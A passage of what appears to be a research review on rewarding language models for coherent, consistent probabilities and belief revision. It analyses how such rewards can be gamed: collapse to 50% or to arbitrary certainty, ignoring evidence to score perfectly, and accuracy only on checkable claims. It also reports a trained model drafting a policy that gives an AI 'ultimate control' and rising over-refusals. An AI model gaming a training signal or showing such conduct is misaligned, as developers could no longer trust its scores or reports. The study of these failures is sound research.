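This forecaster fails three checks, including the two that best tracked accuracy, which is a point in favour of those two. But it can pass all ten with a small change, which is to treat every base question as an independent coin flip. It then gives 50% to each question, 25% to two of them both happening, 75% to at least one of two happening, and 12.5% to three happening together. The But check requires 0.75 to equal 0.5 + 0.25, and the Cond check requires 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.25. Both hold, yet the forecaster still has a Brier score of 0.25 on the base questions.

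A forecaster can also pass the checks while being completely certain. It picks an arbitrary possible world and gives 100% to whatever is true there and 0% to everything else. If A is false and B is true in that world, "A or B" gets 100%, which equals the 0% for A plus the 100% for "B but not A". Cond requires zero times the credence in B given A to equal zero, which is true for any value of that credence. In ExpEvidence, the term for "not B" drops out, leaving 0% on both sides. The other checks hold for similar reasons. If coin flips decide what is true in the chosen world, this forecaster gets about half of the base questions wrong and has an expected Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as always saying 50%.

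Paleka and colleagues expect that a model will find it hard to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world, which is plausible for models trained on other things. But the coin-flip forecaster only needs to recognise the logical form of each question. The forecaster with the imagined world must also remember that world between queries, but a simple rule such as "nothing on the list will happen" would be enough. Neither type was among the tested forecasters, so we can't tell from the observed correlations how likely a model is to become one when a developer rewards consistency.

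### Adjusting forecasts until they pass

Before rewarding a model for consistency, a developer could try the easier step of making an already trained model's answers more consistent. Fluri and colleagues tried this by instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They treat this as a small piece of evidence that improving one kind of consistency need not improve the others.

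Paleka and colleagues built a more systematic version called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates logically related questions and asks an ordinary model to forecast each one. It then calculates the consistent credences that a bettor would use to extract the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the adjusted credence for the original question. If the model gives 50% to a question and 60% to a paraphrase, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 55%.

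This doesn't guarantee consistency even on the targeted check. Suppose the model gives 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster then combines 60% with 70% when asked about the first paraphrase and returns about 65%, which contradicts the 55% it gave for the original question. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to its own output, up to four levels deep. They estimated that using all ten checks at four levels would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tested only a few combinations, with the small model GPT-4o-mini.

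The table gives the guaranteed-profit scores and Brier scores on news questions. Lower is better throughout.

| Adjusted to pass | Score on the targeted check, before and after | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four levels | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four levels | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four levels | 0.036 → 0.003; 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
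| ExpEvidence, four rounds | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved the check it targeted. Adjusting for negation produced a small Goodhart failure. It cut violations of the negation check by almost 90%, but the score on Cond, the check that had tracked accuracy best, worsened from 0.062 to 0.131, and the forecasts became less accurate. The paraphrase and expected-evidence adjustments did improve accuracy a little, perhaps because combining several estimates of the same probability cancels some of the noise. Overall, Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the checks they hadn't targeted.

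The average over all ten checks remained a better measure of forecasting skill than the targeted scores. It ranks the five forecasters in the table in the same order as the Brier score, except that the last two are swapped. Five variants of one small model are weak evidence, but they suggest that checks nobody has optimised for can remain useful measures after the targeted ones no longer are.

These results are consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees that some coherent replacement for incoherent credences has a better total score whatever happens. The bettor's guaranteed profit is such an improvement, measured by the logarithmic score and added up over the whole set of questions. However, ArbitrageForecaster returns only one credence from each set, and the Brier scores in the table cover only those returned answers, for which the theorem gives no individual guarantee.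 If a model handles negated questions worse than ordinary ones, as may have happened here, the adjustment will tend to move its better answers towards its worse ones.

Conversely, Matta and colleagues found that common methods of reducing calibration error left violations of coherence unchanged. In their tests, models that appeared well calibrated were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. So although consistency and accuracy tend to go together across models, improving one in a given model may not improve the other.

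None of these experiments changed a model's weights. ArbitrageForecaster is a program wrapped around GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning on a consistency score would do. Paleka and colleagues leave open whether such training would improve forecasts, but warn that a model could learn to "Goodhart" consistency if it became a training metric, since ArbitrageForecaster's forecasts had already become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

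One proposed defence is adversarial training, in which a second AI system looks for checks that the model will fail. Evidence from chess suggests that such a search would find more contradictions than random sampling. When Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on rotated and mirrored versions of the same position, a search aimed at its weaknesses found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random positions did. An adversary would soon catch a model that answers 50% to everything, because a single "but" question exposes it. It would not catch the coin-flip forecaster, because that forecaster's answers contain no contradictions.

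## Training a model to be coherent

ArbitrageForecaster adjusted a model's forecasts after the model had made them. A developer could instead penalise the model for contradictions during training until its answers need no adjustment. Several researchers argued for this in 2026, and two studies that year trained language models this way.

### The case for scoring answers together

Ordinary training scores each answer by itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this misses contradictions between answers. In their example, one user asks a model to confirm that the flavouring MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and the model says yes to both. A rater who sees only one conversation may find nothing wrong. Pres and colleagues therefore propose rewarding a model for sets of answers that are consistent with each other. They expect this to be practical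 because checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than producing a consistent answer.

For probabilities, Andrews proposes adding a penalty equal to the guaranteed profit of the best Dutch book against the model's answers. This penalty catches every contradiction in a set of answers, not just those on a hand-picked list. Andrews also suggests having a second model search for questions that expose contradictions, and counting contradictions between different wordings of one question. Andrews and Sarkar add that the penalty is exact, so it may be a less noisy training signal than a learned judge's score.

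*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that larger models and more data will remove these contradictions without special training. Suppose half of the texts about a disputed claim come from authors who assert it and half from authors who deny it. The first group writes formally 70% of the time and the second group 30%. A model that predicts text perfectly will then give the claim a probability of 70% after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A bettor trading with the model at those probabilities can buy a $1 bet on the claim for 30 cents, sell the same bet back for 70 cents, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

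Dragonevskiy argues that the model shouldn't treat a user's choice of wording or language as evidence about the claim, even though style does reveal something about the people who wrote its training texts. Training on text prediction can't teach the model this, because it never compares the answers to two versions of the same question.

Pres and colleagues, like Andrews, would not train on coherence alone. They warn that a model can avoid contradictions by becoming overcautious. They suggest either combining the consistency reward with ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers, or adding it at the end of training with a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model.

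### Matching a model's descriptions to its behaviour

*Position* contains no experiments, but some of its authors soon ran two in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded models when their descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour. In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to imitate 100 biased coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads between 10% and 90%. It also learned to state that probability for half of the coins. It saw only flips of the rest, and it could imitate them but couldn't say how biased they were.

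Consistency training then covered 40 of the coins in the second half. The model stated a probability of heads, and its reward was the average log-probability of its own flips under that probability. If 70 out of 100 flips were heads, stating 70% earned −0.61, compared with −0.69 for 50% and −0.76 for 90%.

Pres and colleagues measured the accuracy of the statements with R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than always giving the average bias. R² against the coins' true biases rose from −0.40 to 0.60. It reached 0.63 on ten coins left out of the consistency training, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins directly.

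Training for consistency can make stated probabilities more accurate even though the reward never uses the true values, but the conditions here were favourable. The model's flips already reflected the true biases because it had learned them from data with those biases, and an extra penalty kept the flips from changing. Training only had to make the stated probabilities match the flips. If the model had also been free to change its flips, it could have earned a perfect score by flipping heads every time and stating 100%. When a model gives conflicting answers about a claim that never resolves, the developer doesn't know which answer is closer to the truth, so she doesn't know which to hold fixed.

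In the second experiment, Llama stated rules about which requests it would refuse. Eight copies of Llama, prompted with different moral outlooks, judged whether its responses followed those rules. Training the rules to fit the behaviour made them much more accurate. Another model wrote requests that Llama should refuse under its own rules, and Llama refused 36% of them before this training and 92% afterwards. Training the behaviour to fit the rules cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 15% to 0.5%.

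These gains depended on several safeguards. Without them, models often ended up reporting the same principle, "be safe", in every situation, and almost any behaviour is compatible with that principle. A model that says it refuses everything, and does so, is also perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific criteria, used a jury instead of a single judge, and added a reward for engaging with requests. Even so, training the behaviour raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

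The safeguards also left some loopholes. One trained version, when asked how it handles requests about subjects such as human control over AI, gave the rule that it would not write instructions for hacking credit cards or descriptions of suicide methods. It then drafted a company policy that gave an AI assistant "ultimate control" over which projects to prioritise. All eight jurors judged the policy consistent with the rule, although their instructions told them to reject rules unrelated to the request.

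A lack of varied data caused a similar problem with a second model, Qwen3-8B. The model complied with nearly every request, so a vague rule and a precise one could get similar scores. Its consistency was high from the start, but there were few chances during training to test when it would refuse.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy applied the idea to credences, which he read from the probabilities a model assigns to answer words such as "yes" and "no". Before training anything, he measured the incoherence of four small models as guaranteed profit per unit staked, and committed to ending the project if it was typically below 0.05. It was below that threshold, with a median of 0.024 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and almost zero for the version with about 7 billion parameters.

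He accepted this conclusion for his chosen measure, but a closer look revealed two kinds of contradiction that didn't show up in the median. The models' credences in a claim and its negation often didn't add up to 100%. The models also gave the same claim different credences in different formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. Betting against the 1.5B model across these two formats earned an average guaranteed profit of 0.15.

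Dragonevskiy then designed a training objective around these two contradictions. The model minimises:

task loss + λ × (the bettor's guaranteed profit)

The task loss is an ordinary penalty for wrong answers to factual questions with known answers. The number λ sets how much the profit counts. The bettor makes two kinds of bet, each with a simple formula for the profit per unit staked:

- For a claim with credence p and its negation with credence q, the profit is |p + q − 1| / 2.
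- For one claim with credence p in the first format and r in the second, the profit is |p − r| / 2. Credences of 80% and 60% give 0.10.

In the first training experiment, λ was 1. Four runs trained the 1.5B model with the bettor, differing only in their random seeds, and four control runs used the same material without the bettor. The table shows averages over the runs on material not used in training. The last row covers chained reasoning, such as concluding that A is older than C because A is older than B and B is older than C.

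| | Before training | Task loss only | Task loss and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation bets (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit on format bets (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chained reasoning | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The bettor almost eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations, and the improvement carried over to claims the model hadn't seen in training. Training on facts alone did not have this effect, and seems to have made negation worse. But the model was less accurate with the bettor than without it. Dragonevskiy had expected no loss of accuracy, based on an extension of the theorem of Predd and colleagues, but that guarantee doesn't cover training that rewards coherence of any kind.

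The runs behind these averages differed widely. One worked as intended, with low incoherence, 85.5% accuracy on facts and 97.5% on chained reasoning. In two others, accuracy on chained reasoning fell from 72% before training to chance.

Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse in the failures. In one, every credence was 50%. In the other, the credences were extreme and agreed with one another but not with the facts. Like the forecasters that pass consistency checks without any knowledge, a model in either state gives the bettor no inconsistency to exploit. Ordinary training produced such models in two of four runs.

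These failures appeared even though the objective included a penalty for wrong answers to factual questions. The run that worked scored 85.5% on those questions and the average across all four runs was 78.9%, so the other three must have averaged about 77%. A developer who looked only at factual accuracy might have noticed a modest decline and missed the collapse.

### Adding an anchor

Dragonevskiy's explanation was that the objective lacked an anchor, a part of the reward that ties the bettor's claims to the truth. In the second experiment, he added a Brier penalty on those claims wherever he knew the answer. If a claim is true, the penalty pushes the model's credence in it towards 100% in both formats and its credence in the negation towards 0%. He also lowered λ to 0.3 and ran ten seeds with the bettor and ten without.

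This time the profit on negation bets was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in the control runs, and the profit on format bets was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy on facts was 84.8% with the bettor and 83.2% without it. That difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the result is good evidence that coherence did little or no harm to accuracy, but not that it made the model more accurate.

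Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, which was the number he required. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one narrowly missed the standard, scoring 84.0% on chained reasoning against a required 85%.

Some of the coherence also spread to transitivity, a relation the bettor never bet on. Transitivity requires, for example, that credences in "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C" fit the credence in "A is higher than C". Training on facts alone raised incoherence on transitivity from 0.0036 to 0.020, but with the bettor and the anchor it fell to 0.0015. These amounts are small, but the direction was the same in all ten runs.

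To separate the effects of the anchor and the bettor, Dragonevskiy repeated the training with the anchor alone:

| | Task loss only | With anchor | With anchor and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation bets (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit on format bets (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negation, because a model that learns the right answers to a claim and its negation learns credences that sum to one. The anchor alone did not help on format bets, so the improvement there came from the bettor. A developer therefore can't expect accuracy training alone to remove every contradiction.

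This comparison isolates what the bettor adds, but the evidence that the anchor prevents collapse is weaker. The best evidence is that four further runs with the anchor and the original λ of 1 averaged 95.1% on chained reasoning, compared with 70.4% in the first experiment. But Dragonevskiy also changed how he chose the final model in the second experiment. Every 200 steps, he scored the current version on coherence and on facts with known answers, and he kept the best one. A run that collapsed late in training could therefore still produce a good final model. He did not test the bettor with this selection rule but without the anchor, so we can't tell how much of the stability came from the anchor and how much from the selection rule. Both use known answers, so neither would be available for claims that never resolve.

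Two further tests make it less likely that the result is specific to one model or one bettor. Phi-3.5-mini, from a different family, became more coherent on both kinds of bet over six runs, and its accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% in the control runs. In the second test, a small neural network replaced the formulas and had to find profitable bets among similar-looking decoys. It learned to put 75% of its budget on real contradictions, and the 1.5B model trained against it became about as coherent as it had with the formulas. A developer could use a learned bettor on ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations in advance. But accuracy on chained reasoning averaged only 73.5% in these runs, so the learned bettor may make training less stable.

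The larger 7B model gave mixed results with the settings from the second experiment. Its profit on negation bets fell from 0.118 to zero, and on format bets from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. In a follow-up, Dragonevskiy tried halving λ to 0.15 and, separately, strengthening the anchor. All four runs, two with each change, were healthy. Larger models may therefore need only different settings, although four runs are too few to be sure. Once more, finding those settings required known answers, because only accuracy showed which runs had collapsed.

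### A measure of confidence

The 7B model had looked almost perfectly coherent before any of this training. To find out why, Dragonevskiy added a column to his results that measures how far each credence is from 50%. He labels it informativeness, but "confidence" is a better name. For a credence p, it is one minus the normalised entropy:

confidence = 1 − H(p) / H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

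Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest at a credence of 50%. Dividing by that maximum puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 50% scores 0, 70% scores 0.12, 90% scores 0.53 and 99% scores 0.92.

The 7B model almost always scored close to 1. Even its tenth-percentile score was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question, so about nine in ten of its credences were above 95% or below 5%. Like the forecaster with the imagined world, a model that is nearly certain of everything can easily pass many coherence tests.

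On some topics, the model gave near-certain probabilities even to answers that contradicted each other. Its median incoherence was 0.43 on comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 on comparisons of river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for these bets. On capital cities, where it was accurate, the median was zero. The low overall median didn't reflect the model's overconfidence or these contradictions.

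The scores in the confidence column don't measure whether the certainty is justified, because the formula doesn't include whether each claim is true and gives 99% and 1% the same score. If a model assigns 99% to every true claim and 1% to every false one, swapping those probabilities leaves its confidence score at 0.92 but raises its Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.98. No score computed from credences alone can measure how well a model separates true claims from false ones.

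The column is still useful for detecting the first form of collapse, since a model that always answers 50% scores zero. But it would be a poor addition to the reward, because a model rewarded for both coherence and confidence does best by being completely certain of an arbitrary but consistent set of claims, which is the second form of collapse.

Comparing confidence across different kinds of claims is more informative. Some of Dragonevskiy's questions were about invented people and places, which a model can't know about. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, was more confident about real things than invented ones by 0.34 to 0.48, as you would expect if its confidence depends on what it knows. A developer can make this comparison without outcomes, but the comparison can't show which of the confident answers are right.

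### Claims with no answers to anchor on

As Dragonevskiy puts it, "a coherent flat-earther is unexploitable by logical books", and knowledge comes only from the anchor. For claims that never resolve, it is an open question how much an anchor on other claims can help.

Logic transfers some information from one claim to another, but often very little. Suppose a model has learned from resolved questions to make good ten-year forecasts, and it gives a 2% chance to a pandemic that kills more than 500 million people in the next ten years. To be coherent, it must give at least a 2% chance to such a pandemic in the next hundred years. Any credence from 2% to 100% is coherent with the ten-year forecast, and the bettor has no reason to prefer one over another.

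Dragonevskiy proposes letting the model state a range instead of a single number, but has not tested this. A bettor can't guarantee a profit against a set of ranges if at least one coherent set of credences fits inside them. Ranges would let a model express ignorance honestly, but it could also avoid a guaranteed loss by answering 0% to 100% for every claim. Dragonevskiy conjectures that penalties on claims with known answers would keep the ranges from becoming too wide or too narrow.

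The anchor could also help indirectly, if a model that learns to report the truth about checkable claims does the same for the rest. This is plausible, but evidence from related methods gives reason for caution. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting true answers out of models without labels for the questions being asked, including methods that learn from easier questions. On a data set of political statements, almost all of the methods gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than they matched the facts, even when the prompt asked about correctness. A model could follow a similar pattern on unresolvable claims without contradicting itself.

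A model may also lack the relevant information. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels data without human answers, partly by requiring the labels to be logically consistent. In one test, the correct label depended on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model could not have known about the preference.

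The closest thing to an unresolvable claim in Dragonevskiy's experiments is a claim about invented people or places. He left these claims without an anchor because the honest answer is about 50%. But he reports confidence only for models before training, so his results don't show whether the trained models stayed near 50% on these claims or became certain. Claims about invented people or places are also an easier case than most unresolvable claims. Historians and epidemiologists have evidence about their questions, so an answer of 50% could mean either honest uncertainty or collapse, and nobody could check which.

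The first experiment is perhaps the better guide to practice. The model learned true answers to factual questions while the bettor rewarded any coherent credences, and two of the four runs collapsed. This resembles training a model for accuracy on resolvable claims and for coherence on unresolvable ones. A model trained that way might also learn to tell the two kinds of claim apart and give accurate credences where someone can check them but merely coherent ones elsewhere, in which case tests on resolvable claims would not reveal the problem.

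Researchers could test for this by treating some resolvable claims as if they had no answers. The bettor would bet on these claims in training, the anchor would leave them out, and the researchers would use the answers only at the end, to check whether the credences had become more accurate or just more coherent. Dragonevskiy's test of factual accuracy doesn't answer this question, because it used facts that were absent from training, so the bettor had never bet on them. A convincing test would also need harder material than his short template sentences about capitals, heights and ages, for which even a small model can learn the right answers quickly.

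## Scores for how a model revises its beliefs

Dragonevskiy's bettor compares credences that a model states at one time. A developer can also check how those credences change as evidence arrives. Evidence keeps arriving even on claims that never resolve. For example, a historian finds a new letter, or an epidemiologist publishes a better estimate of how often viruses jump from animals to people. A rational forecaster's revisions follow a rule that a program can check without knowing whether the claim is true.

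### Why the next revision should be unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim 30% and knows that a study on it will appear tomorrow. If she expects the study to raise her credence on average, she already has a reason to raise it today. Once she has acted on every such reason, today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Write A for the claim and E for a favourable study. The proof takes two lines:

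P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)
= P(A and E) + P(A and not E) = P(A)

Suppose a forecaster's current estimate is 30% and she is waiting for the result of a study. She sees a 40% chance that the study will be favourable and raise her estimate to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will be unfavourable and lower it to 10%. The average of her possible new estimates is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%, which equals her current estimate. A fall is more likely than a rise, but the rise would be larger, so the two balance. When people say that she can't predict the direction of her next revision, they mean that her expected revision is zero.

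The expected-evidence check used by Paleka and colleagues tests the same equation by asking for the conditional credences in advance. The scores discussed here use revisions that a model actually makes, which can reveal errors in its probabilities. The rule holds under the forecaster's own probabilities, so if those are wrong, real evidence can move her in ways that other people could have predicted.

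A model might give 80% to half of a set of claims and 20% to the rest, even though coin flips decide them all. Its credences can be perfectly coherent, so no test of coherence could find the error. But if evidence then settles every claim and the model accepts it, the 80% credences fall by 30 points on average and the 20% credences rise by 30, which reveals the error.

### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the rule into a regression. A language model reasons step by step about a question. A second model, the judge, reads the reasoning and records a probability before the first step and after each later one. A program then fits a straight line to the revisions:

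revision = β₀ + M × (credence before the revision)

The score is the slope M, and its expected value is zero for a rational forecaster. A positive slope means that credences that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. The study's term for this is belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that the high credences tend to fall relative to the low ones.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite counterarguments. The rest were about whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

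With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question set and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.103 means that a claim starting at 80% gains about five points per reasoning step relative to one starting at 30%. Telling a model to doubt its first opinion hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. Debate between two copies of a model worked better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

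On forecasting questions, combinations with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. The study did not establish this link for conference decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy label, and could not test it for opinions on r/ChangeMyView, which have no outcomes. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from the forecasting questions, where entrenchment was weakest.

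A positive slope may also partly reflect how persuasive the judge found one-sided reasoning, because the judge was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The judge was usually GPT-4o, whose ratings correlated at between 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people and three other models, but the same reasoning could persuade all of them.

Random errors in the recorded credences cause a different problem, which Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. If an error makes today's credence look too high, the next revision will tend to look like a fall even when nothing has changed. For a rational forecaster whose true credences have variance V, independent errors with variance σ² give an expected slope of about:

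−σ² / (V + σ²)

If true credences typically vary by 20 percentage points and the errors by 10, the errors alone produce a slope of −0.2. In a simulation of a rational agent, Akke and colleagues found a slope of −0.035, nearly as large as the average effect on forecasting questions but in the opposite direction. Their correction uses the credence recorded one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the revision, and it brought the slope to 0.002. Because independent errors lower the slope, they can't explain the positive slopes in the original study and may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

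Even with this correction, five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had negative slopes when they proposed experiments in chemistry and biology and then saw the results. They overreacted to data instead of entrenching. If a developer pooled the two kinds of task, the errors might cancel and produce a slope near zero.

### Perfect scores without learning from evidence

He et al. suggest training on the Martingale Score as future work but did not try it. We can work out from the formula what behavior such a reward would allow.

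A model that never revises has a slope of zero, whatever evidence it sees. The model that gave 80% and 20% to coin flips would get a slope of −1 if it accepted the evidence, and a perfect score of zero if it ignored it. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for ignoring evidence that would reveal a mistake. In a model that reasons aloud, never revising could mean choosing an answer in the first line and defending it to the end. Most people would call that entrenchment too, but the score can't detect it.

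Revisions that are pure noise can also earn a perfect score. A model could start every claim at 50% and, whenever it reads anything, move ten points up or down on a coin flip until it reaches 0% or 100%. Its next revision would always average zero, but it would end up certain of everything and wrong half of the time. Noise earns a perfect score only if it accumulates like this. A model that picks a fresh number around 60% each time would fail, because an unusually high answer tends to be followed by a lower one.

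Someone who sees only a model's credences can't tell whether it is learning or accumulating noise. *Embedding martingale diffusions as binary posteriors in sequential inference* (2026) notes that a martingale between 0 and 1 can be realised as a posterior probability, the credence of a rational observer who has seen some evidence. So the coin-flipping model's credences could have come from a forecaster who was reading informative reports.

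Predictable revisions can also go unpenalised, because the score uses only the slope. A model that raised every credence by five points would score zero, although anyone could predict its next revision. A developer could fix this by also penalising the intercept, β₀.

Adding another standard test of rational revision doesn't remove the two main loopholes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a test based on the size of revisions. A rational forecaster's squared revisions must equal, in expectation, the fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a credence p. For the forecaster who starts at 30%, both are 0.06, since her uncertainty falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.15. But this equality holds for every martingale, including a model that never revises, for which both quantities are zero, and the coin-flipping model, for which both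 are 0.01 on the first step.

Informative revisions and noise differ in their effect on accuracy. If the forecaster at 30% is calibrated and the study is informative, her expected Brier score improves by 0.06, the same as her expected movement. When revisions are noise, the expected Brier score gets worse by the amount of the movement. Measuring that difference requires outcomes.

### What happened when researchers trained on revisions

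Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, fine-tuned models to reduce violations of the martingale property, though in a setting without new evidence. A model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in one list, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each option before each answer. If the property holds, the probabilities expected several answers ahead equal the current ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

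The training penalty, called a self-consistency loss, compares the model's average prediction at an earlier position in the list with its average prediction at a later one. It holds the later prediction fixed and pulls the earlier one towards it. This is sensible when a revision is predictable, because the model learns to make it earlier.

Drift fell substantially in both trained models, Llama and OLMo-3-7B. The table compares accuracy and expected calibration error before and after training. In every case the prompt also contained five answers the model had given separately, which by itself reduces drift.

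| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| Llama, AI2-ARC | 80.7% | 80.5% | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| OLMo, TinyMMLU | 54.0% | 52.0% | 0.151 | 0.299 |
| OLMo, AI2-ARC | 74.4% | 73.0% | 0.148 | 0.192 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 73.0% | 77.0% | 0.236 | 0.159 |

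Accuracy stayed about the same, allowing for the small size of the tests (at most 200 questions each). Calibration improved in three cases and got worse in three. These changes are hard to attribute to the training, because the researchers took the credences before training from the frequencies in a long list of answers and those after training from the probabilities for a single answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing violations doesn't guarantee good calibration, and they warn that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

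The experiment measured how far the average prediction drifted, but not the size of individual revisions, so it doesn't show whether the trained models revised less. In this task, never revising would have been the right behaviour, since a model's own random answers contain no new evidence about the question. The experiment shows that a model can learn to drift less without losing accuracy, but it can't show whether the same training would make a model ignore real evidence, such as a new study.

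In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) trained models on a stricter standard that involves evidence. They ask a model for its credence in a claim, and for the probability of some piece of evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the credence the model should have after seeing the evidence. If a model starts at 30% and considers the evidence 80% likely if the claim is true and 40% likely if it is false, it should move to 46%. A model that stays at 30% fails, and one that moves at random usually fails too.

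The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its answers that followed Bayes' rule most closely. In a separate run, they rewarded the model for preferring the more consistent of two answers. One aim was to reduce sycophancy, here the tendency to move towards an opinion because the user holds it. Before training, a user's stated opinion shifted the model's belief by an average amount equivalent to going from 50% to 76%. After training, the shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 68% with the first method and to 67% with the second. But when they sampled five answers per question, the first method increased the shift, which was equivalent to going from 50% to 62% before training and to 68% after.

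This standard also has a loophole if the model can change its statements about the evidence. It could rate every piece of evidence as equally likely whether a claim is true or false, and then never revise its beliefs. Atwell and colleagues avoided this by calculating the targets before training, from the model's statements at that point. Those statements may still be wrong, in which case the reward trains the model to apply its misjudgement consistently.

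### Evidence of known strength

A developer needs evidence whose strength she knows independently of the model, such as coin flips, to detect whether the model ignores or misjudges evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) that an observer with no initial view of a coin's bias should give heads a 50% probability on the next toss after seeing either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. One more head should raise that probability to 60% in the first case but only to about 51% in the second.

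Nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, were given a set of earlier tosses and then new ones. The size of the revisions was used to calculate the weight of each model's old belief, measured in new tosses. After 64 earlier tosses, the correct weight is 64. The weights ranged from 20 to 53 when the earlier tosses were listed one by one, and from 9 to 151 when only the totals were given. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67.

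A developer could add to the Martingale Score a test that presents evidence of varying strength and compares each of the model's revisions with the one that Bayes' rule requires, measuring both in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). If she plots the model's revisions against the required ones, correct revisions lie on a line with a slope of one. The slope is zero for a model that never revises, and zero on average for one that revises at random. She should also check how widely the revisions scatter around the line, because a model that added random noise to correct revisions could still have a slope of one.

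For claims about history or future pandemics, nobody knows exactly how strong the real evidence is. The developer could invent evidence, such as a hypothetical test with stated error rates, but a model trained on such cases might learn to handle only evidence in that form. This is a serious worry because Li and colleagues found that replacing a list of tosses with its totals changed how much weight the models gave the evidence.

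Even a model that responds correctly to all evidence can start from an arbitrary credence. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. One model moves from 1% to about 4%, and another from 50% to 80%. Both revisions are correct, but if little more evidence ever arrives, the two models will keep disagreeing.

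## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Most of the scores so far use a model's stated probabilities. Agreement scores can instead use samples, which are the model's repeated answers to one question. These answers can differ because the model generates text partly at random. If the answer is "true" in 14 of 20 samples, a developer can treat 70% as the model's credence in the claim.

### The share of matching answers

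When a problem takes several steps to solve, an answer that a model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be right, because different mistakes usually lead to different answers while correct solutions all lead to the same one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) builds on this correlation and on the related finding that the most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer.

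Majority-vote reward uses the share of a model's answers that agree with its most common answer as a training signal. The model answers each question several times, typically between 8 and 64. A program finds the most common answer and gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches it and 0 to the rest. A pairwise-agreement reward instead draws two answers and rewards the model if they match. Both rewards work on any question whose answers are short enough to compare.

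### The early case for majority voting

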